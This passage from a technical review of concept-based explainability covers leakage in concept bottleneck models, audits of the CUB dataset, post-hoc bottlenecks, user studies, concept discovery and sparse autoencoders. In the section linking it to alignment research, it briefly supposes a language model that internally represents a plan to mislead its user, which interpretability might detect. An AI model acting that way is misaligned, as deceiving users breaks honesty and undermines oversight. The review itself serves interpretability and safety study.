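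One remedy for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as a way to prevent leakage with some loss of accuracy, but Mahinpei and colleagues warned that leakage may persist whatever form the scores take. Their warning is plausible on CUB because, if every species has its own fixed list of attributes, a model can recognize the species by any means and then output the matching list of zeros and ones.

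### The audit of CUB

In October 2026, Saralajew, Pastor, Poeta and Shaker investigated where the accuracy on CUB comes from. Pastor and Poeta also co-wrote the survey. Much of the field depends on this dataset. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 used it.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) first compared the species-level labels with the original labels, which came from one online worker per picture. The two agreed on about 82% of picture-concept pairs, and on only 84% when the worker was certain. Some attributes are not visible in a given picture, and majority voting removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked a concept as present when it was absent from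 the species-level labels.

A detector that followed the per-image labels exactly would therefore score about 82% against the species-level labels. Standard CBMs and CEMs score about 95%, which suggests that they infer many attributes from the species instead of detecting them in the image.

The team then trained classifiers on the true per-image labels without the images. The best reached 37.5% species accuracy, while published models commonly report 70% or more. Higher accuracy than 37.5% is possible, because the workers made mistakes and yes-or-no labels omit gradations that a camera records, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

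#### Information that bypasses the scores

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the models' predictions depend on their visible concept scores by training linear probes to predict the species from those scores and, for CEMs, from the internal vectors.

| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
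| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| Standard CBM, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| Standard CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |

With per-image labels, the scores a user would see could not account for 15 points of the CEM's accuracy. The probe on the vectors recovered all 15, so the vectors contained the missing information. The standard CBM had a much smaller gap, but its scores also carried information beyond the true labels. The scores alone supported 57% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the true labels.

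#### Information inside the scores

A typical image network bases each score on nearly the whole picture, so the extra information in the scores could come from anywhere in it. To limit this, the team used BagNet, a network whose features each depend on one small patch. They trained it only on the species-level concept labels and again measured how accurately a probe could predict species from the scores.

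| Area behind each feature | Species accuracy from scores | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

The drop from 72% to 43% came with a loss of only about five points of concept accuracy, which suggests that much of the species information came from outside the relevant part. Some of the lost information may have been legitimate, though, because a 33-pixel patch can miss a wing's shape or a pattern spread over several parts. Swapping the network also changes more than the patch size. Saralajew and colleagues note that 43% is close to what the true labels support, but the same restricted model reached only 25% with per-image labels. They place both figures in a "reference band" around 37% without saying how wide it is, so the match is loose.

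Joint training restored species information to the concept scores. In the 33-pixel model, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but the scores became less accurate measures of the bird attributes they were named after, with concept accuracy falling from 90% to 71%.

A concept score is usually a dot product, so it can rise because the activation vector gets longer, even if the vector points no more towards the concept. In a standard concept bottleneck model, vector lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing all the lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

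#### Blurring the body part

Small patches also show which part of the bird produced a score. With species-level labels, the strongest patch lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head identifies a species well, and the model relied on it even for concepts about the body, wings and tail. With per-image labels, the shares were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

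Finally, the team blurred the part of the image that a concept refers to. In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the concept's score fell by 0.034 on average, just 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, which a user watching the scores could hardly have explained. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average fall was 0.437, or 0.355 more than for a random area. The fall was much larger for the head (0.755) than for other parts (0.135).

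The species-level labels encourage this behaviour. They mark a tail colour as present whether or not the tail is in the picture, so training does not penalise a model for ignoring the tail. The behaviour also makes corrections less meaningful. If the "curved beak" score mostly reflects the species, a person who corrects it after looking at the beak is mostly changing the model's evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues argue this from the results above and did not test corrections.

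### Whether leakage does harm

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counters that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognize reptiles unless information about scales gets through some other way. With only 22 of the CUB concepts, an independently trained CBM reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate.

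Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The leaked information must supply what the concept list lacks, and the information about each named concept must stay in the component that a correction changes. The second condition is hard to enforce directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on the class prediction the model makes after someone sets every concept to its true value. Corrections to the large hybrid model did little until this loss was added, and then worked well.

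The extra loss also affected which concepts had the largest weights. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights in the hybrid model with those in the independent CBM. With the extra loss, the two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent CBMs trained from different random starts. Without it, they shared 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections, but weaker evidence that the model stays readable, because the 26 extra points of accuracy depend on unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign and ask only that researchers locate it before crediting the accuracy to the concepts, so the two sides disagree less than their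 papers' titles suggest.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested how much leaky models can make up for a missing concept, using drawings of robots whose type depends on known body parts. When the concept list omitted some foot shapes, none of the four designs tested, including CEMs, beat an ordinary network's 88% accuracy, even with every listed concept corrected. The CEM's vectors did contain the omitted foot shapes, but in a form its class predictor could not use.

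They also found that corrections sometimes lowered accuracy. With concept labels from the image-and-text model CLIP, a CBM's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after they corrected every concept they judged uncertain. To find out why, they rounded the model's own concept scores to 0 or 1 instead of correcting them. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though none of the model's answers about the concepts had changed. The model had relied on the decimals in the scores, which any intervention removed.

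### Bottlenecks added to a finished network

A standard CBM needs concept labels on its own training pictures. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) introduced a version that avoids this requirement and leaves a trained network unchanged. The developer finds a direction in latent space for each concept, for example a CAV, and measures how far each picture's activations extend along it. A simple classifier then predicts the class from these measurements. If accuracy is too low, the developer can add a second predictor that uses the raw activations to capture what the concepts miss. This recovers accuracy, but *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that it makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck.

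In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the original network. Real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions.

A classifier can sometimes bypass a concept bottleneck by recovering the layer's original activations, even from meaningless concepts. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two meaningless "concepts", $c_1 = 2a_1 + a_2$ and $c_2 = a_1 - a_2$. Then $a_1 = (c_1 + c_2)/3$ and $a_2 = (c_1 - 2c_2)/3$, so the classifier can recover both activations and proceed as if there were no bottleneck. A real layer may have hundreds of activations, but they tend to vary in far fewer independent directions.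 Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations vary in $m$ directions within a flat subspace, $m$ random concepts can be enough to recover them exactly.

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that post-hoc concepts match their names. This doesn't mean the real concepts are meaningless, so Schmalwasser and colleagues tested them directly on artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They learned the concepts from abstract patterns and then applied them to the shapes. Concept accuracy fell from 98% to 77%, but the final classifier still had 100% accuracy. When they replaced it with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, accuracy dropped to 21%, which showed that the trained classifier had been compensating for inaccurate concepts.

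Labels from other AI models caused similar trouble. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, the trained classifier was again perfect, but the correct rule got only 4%, where guessing would get about 3%. Random mistakes did much less harm, and the learned concepts were still 98% accurate after the team flipped 25% of the true labels at random. Random errors tend to cancel out, unlike errors that follow a pattern, such as labelling every stretch of water "boat". The 4% probably overstates the problem for ordinary pictures, because plain shapes on a white background are a hard test for a detector trained on natural photographs.

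### Whether the concepts help people decide

The survey's tables show that few inventors of these models have tested them on users. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in all. Participants in one study judged whether emails were fraudulent, and those in the other told two species of sparrow apart. Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. Some worked without the model, while others saw its label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that they could change.

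| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. Concepts did help when the model was wrong. Participants who could see but not change the concepts were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. For birds, only the two groups with concepts did reliably better than people working alone, and neither reliably beat the group that saw only the label.

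About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Those who did so in the bird task were 86% accurate, compared with 79% for the label-only group, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). This comparison is no longer randomized, and more careful people may be more likely to change concepts. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the inactive participants made no difference in the email task. That supports their case a little, though diligence might matter more with birds.

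People mostly used the feature as intended. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In both studies, people who changed concepts rated the model lower on whether it was better than a novice, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes, but their overall trust in it did not differ reliably from that of other participants.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people actively work with them. It is easier to check whether a bird has a striped chest than whether an email creates time pressure. The bird study was also a favourable test because it used two species and six concepts, while CUB has 200 species and 112 concepts. The team chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand, because the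 species-level labels could have confused participants.

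## Finding concepts without labels, and the link to alignment research

TCAV and supervised concept bottleneck models are limited to concepts that someone thought of beforehand. Other methods extract concepts from a network's activations, to be named afterwards. Early methods of this kind explained image classifiers. Researchers now use a closely related technique, the sparse autoencoder, to study language models.

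### Clustering fragments of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). It needs only a trained classifier and some pictures of one class. They took 50 pictures per class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. That gives 145 segments per picture and 7,250 per class. They resized each segment to fit the classifier, ran it through the network and recorded the activations at a late layer.

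A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted the segments into 25 groups, putting segments that lie close together in latent space in the same group. Ghorbani and colleagues kept the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group and dropped groups that came from only a few pictures. Asphalt, for example, appears in nearly every photograph of a police van and forms a group, while a patch of grass from one photograph does not. Each remaining group counts as a concept and gets a TCAV score, with its segments as the example pictures.

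The players' jerseys were the most important concept for the class "basketball", ahead of the ball. The team checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. An analyst using TCAV alone would have had to suspect that the jerseys mattered before testing for them.

The groups made sense to people. In an odd-one-out test with six images per question, thirty participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants found it harder to name the concepts. On average, 56% of them described a concept with the most common word or a synonym. ACE had already removed the segments that fitted each group badly, which makes the 99% less impressive.

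The classifier's predictions also depended on these concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important ones from test pictures, the classifier mislabeled more than 80% of the pictures it had previously labeled correctly. They also pasted segments from the top four concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes they tested, the classifier recognized more than 80% of these collages, so it could often recognize a class even when the parts were not in the right arrangement.

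ACE can return near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. It also keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments (25 groups of up to 40), and its output doesn't show how much the discarded segments contributed to the prediction.

### Splitting activations into parts

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, addressed this problem with a method called ICE. A late layer of an image network has a grid of positions, each with its own list of activations. ICE approximates every list as a sum of a few fixed lists, the concepts, each multiplied by a score:

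$$V \approx SP, \qquad S \ge 0, \quad P \ge 0$$

Each row of $V$ contains the activations at one position, each row of $P$ represents one concept, and $S$ contains the scores. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to one another.

Suppose a position has the activations (4, 3, 3) and the concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Twice the first concept plus once the second gives exactly (4, 3, 3), so the concept scores are 2 and 1. If the class score is the sum of the first two activations, it equals 7. The first concept contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the second contributes 1. Adding these contributions turns the explanation back into a prediction, which can be compared with the original.

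Zhang and colleagues compared this factorization with k-means clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most and allows negative scores. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, the non-negative factorization came close, and k-means did worst.

They then tested whether people could recognize the concepts. Each of 157 participants saw pictures with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, each illustrated with example pictures. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

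| Network and pictures | Non-negative parts | Clusters | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA, the most faithful method, was thus the hardest to interpret. On ImageNet, participants were about as confident with PCA's concepts as with the others, so asking them whether they understood the concepts would not have revealed the problem. The advantage of non-negative parts over clusters is less certain, since it was statistically reliable only for Inception-V3.

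### Complete but unreadable

The completeness score described earlier compares the accuracy recoverable from the concepts with the model's own. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced this score and pointed out that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of a prediction unexplained. Their method searches for concept directions that maximise completeness. Extra terms in the training objective bring each concept closer to the image patches that best match it and make different concepts less similar.

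They also divide the credit for completeness among the concepts, using Shapley values from game theory. Suppose concept A alone has completeness 0.5, concept B alone has 0.3, and the two together have 0.75. A adds 0.5 if it is added first and 0.45 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.475. B's share, calculated the same way, is 0.275, and the two shares add up to 0.75.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* connects completeness to something easier to measure. It treats a discovery method as an encoder, which turns activations into concept scores, and a decoder, which turns the scores back into activations. The rest of the network, called the prediction head, then computes its output from the rebuilt activations. The main result is

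$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g \cdot \text{RE}$$

RE, the reconstruction error, is the typical distance between the original and rebuilt activations. FE, the fidelity error, is the typical difference between the outputs those activations produce. MCE is the smallest error with which any function of the concept scores could reproduce the original outputs. The constant $L_g$ is the most by which the prediction head can magnify a difference in its input.

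In the ICE example, the head adds the first two activations, so $L_g$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Suppose the true activations are (4.3, 3.4, 3) and the decoder returns (4, 3, 3). The reconstruction error is 0.5, so the output error can be at most 0.71, and it is actually 0.7. If the true activations are instead (4, 3, 3.5), the reconstruction error is still 0.5 and the limit is still 0.71, but the output error is 0 because the head ignores the third activation.

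Real networks are closer to the second case. A ResNet-50 was tested with five discovery methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit when measured just before the final layer, and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. So a high reconstruction error does not mean that the concepts are incomplete, although a low one guarantees near-completeness if $L_g$ is modest.

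The framework's developers acknowledge that none of this makes the concepts readable. An encoder that copied the activations would have no reconstruction error but would explain nothing. The discussion of post-hoc bottlenecks described meaningless "concepts" from which a classifier can recover a layer's activations, and these are complete too. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a complete but incoherent set may mean that the network relies on things that are hard to explain. Or the search may just have chosen badly among many equally complete sets. The comparison of PCA with non-negative parts supports the second explanation, since both described the same networks with similar fidelity.

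### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same encoder and decoder. In the version that De Santis and colleagues use, the activations $a$ become feature scores $h$ and then rebuilt activations $\hat{a}$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

The weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimizes

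$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

averaged over the data. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature scores multiplied by a chosen constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most scores to 0. Another common version has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ highest scores for each input.

The framework puts ACE, ICE and SAEs in a single table, because each rebuilds the activations by adding up concept directions. (For ACE, this covers the clustering but not the filtering.) Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, likewise treat them all as dictionary learning, an older technique for describing data as combinations of learned parts. The methods differ in scale and in how they restrict the scores:

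| | ACE | ICE | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for one input | 1 for the nearest cluster, 0 for the rest | Any non-negative numbers | Non-negative, nearly all 0 |
| Number of concepts | 25 clusters per class before filtering | 5 to 50 per class in tests | Up to 256 times the number of activations |
| Usual material | Pictures of one class | Pictures of one class | Large amounts of varied text |
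| Who names the concepts | People | People | Often another AI model |

With 256 times as many features as activations, a layer with 512 activations would have 131,072 features. Nobody can look through that many by hand, so researchers often give a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to describe the feature. Costa and Tolooshams also cite several studies in which repeated training runs produced different features, which makes it risky to treat any one set as the network's own list of concepts.

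A feature need not match a concept that people have a word for. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and compares it with the set of inputs that activate a feature. A feature could be active on every picture of a tiger and every picture of a car. On this view, whether that feature mixes two concepts depends on which concepts people have words for. Researchers also disagree about this in the dispute over single neurons.

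They also prove limits on what ReLU features can pick out. Suppose features depend only on an animal's size. Each feature is active either above some threshold or below one, so no single feature can be active only for medium-sized animals. Two features can pick these out together if one is active above the lower limit and the other below the upper limit. But no combination of features that must all be active can pick out only small and large animals, because features active for both are also active for medium ones. These results concern what an SAE could represent, and training may not produce features that represent a concept even when the SAE could.

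### Explaining a decision and inspecting a model

Poeta and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability "can be also considered under this lens", and cite work on SAEs and on circuits of concepts that affect the output. The claim is well founded for SAEs, since their mathematics is nearly the same as that of ICE. It fits the rest of mechanistic interpretability less well, because the field also tries to work out the steps by which a network computes its answer, and a list of concepts with importance scores leaves those steps out.

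Concept-based explainability and alignment research differ more in their aims than in their methods. All the post-hoc methods in the survey explain classifiers, mostly by showing a user which concepts influenced a decision. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, so they want to know what a model represents while it works, including things nobody thought to label, and to detect or change those representations. For example, a language model might represent a plan to mislead its user without having an output class for it.

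The jerseys in the basketball pictures were a small discovery of this kind. De Santis and colleagues mention a more striking one, in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess engine AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, using labels can work better than finding concepts without them. Shone and Dunlap, for example, found that trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better than single neurons do. Researchers can also test a concept's direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes. If $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength, the activations $a$ become $a + \alpha d$. This should make the text more about that concept. Researchers can then see from the text whether the direction affects what the model does, which they cannot learn from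 a description of the feature.

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for steering methods. It includes prompts for producing an ordinary response to an instruction and for producing one that works in a given concept, even if the result is not fully coherent. Even simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result underrates SAEs. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. This suggests that the SAEs already contained useful directions and that a large part of the difficulty was choosing the right ones. It is only a partial defence of SAEs, though, because supervision gives up much of the advantage of working without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that features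 chosen only by the interpretability-based parts of their procedure had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts they were labelled with, which is more encouraging for finding unexpected concepts.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, compared SAEs with methods from concept-based explanation on seven language models, each fine-tuned on four sets of texts. Their variant, ClassifSAE, trains an SAE together with a small classifier that must reproduce the language model's predicted label from a subset of the features. This concentrates the features that matter for the task in that subset. They compared ClassifSAE with an ordinary SAE, a method based on Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, and two other methods.

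To measure a feature's effect, Le Bail and colleagues set it to 0 and recorded how often the predicted label changed. They calculated this rate over all sentences and over only those where the feature was active. The difference matters for sparse features. If a feature is active in 1% of sentences and setting it to 0 changes the label in 60% of those, the label changes in only 0.6% of all sentences.

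ClassifSAE's features were sparser and more coherent than the competitors', but it came second on measures of how much the features influence the prediction. It needed up to 83% less training time than HI-Concept, a method trained specifically to find influential concepts. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that influence trades off against readability. Their evidence on readability is indirect, because they used another language model to measure how similar the sentences that activate a feature are. Sentences can resemble one another in topic without sharing the property that the feature responds to.

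Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that score better on the usual measures may not be more useful in practice. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* cites the benchmark SAEBench for this point. The same point limits what the paper's own bound can guarantee about SAEs.

### Bottlenecks built from discovered features

De Santis and colleagues combine the two lines of research by using an SAE to choose the concepts for a bottleneck model. They start from a trained image classifier, train an SAE with at most four times as many features as activations, and remove features that are almost never active. GPT-4.1 then names each remaining feature, and may not use the name of a class. It receives ten pictures that activate the feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not, half of them chosen to look similar.

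An earlier model, DN-CBM, used SAE features directly as the bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues avoid this because they regard a feature's name as "only a hypothesis" about what the feature does. They instead have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 pictures per concept as showing the concept or not, and train a new concept layer on those labels. A classifier then predicts the class using few concepts.

The resulting models were more accurate than earlier bottleneck models that used the same number of concepts per decision. Matching the number of concepts makes the comparison fairer, because a classifier that draws on many concepts has more room for leakage. The extra labelling step probably makes the names more accurate, but the new layer follows GPT-4.1's answers where they differ from the SAE feature, so the explanation holds for the new model and only approximately for the original network. Consistent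 labelling mistakes could also pass into the concepts, as they did with the object detector that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested.

Concept bottlenecks for language models have mostly used concepts chosen in advance. SparseCBM, which Poeta and colleagues describe, classifies text using a separate part of the network for each concept. During use, it can switch off connections between concepts and classes if those connections matter little or have previously led to mistakes. The survey reports some loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary model.

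Poeta and colleagues also cite proposals to insert concept layers into models that generate text or images, so that a person can control the output by changing a concept. Controlling a bottleneck model this way resembles steering, except that training ties each concept to a known place in the network. A fixed list of concepts is easier to draw up for a classifier with a narrow task than for a model that may write about anything, and it cannot reveal a concept the developers did not think to include.
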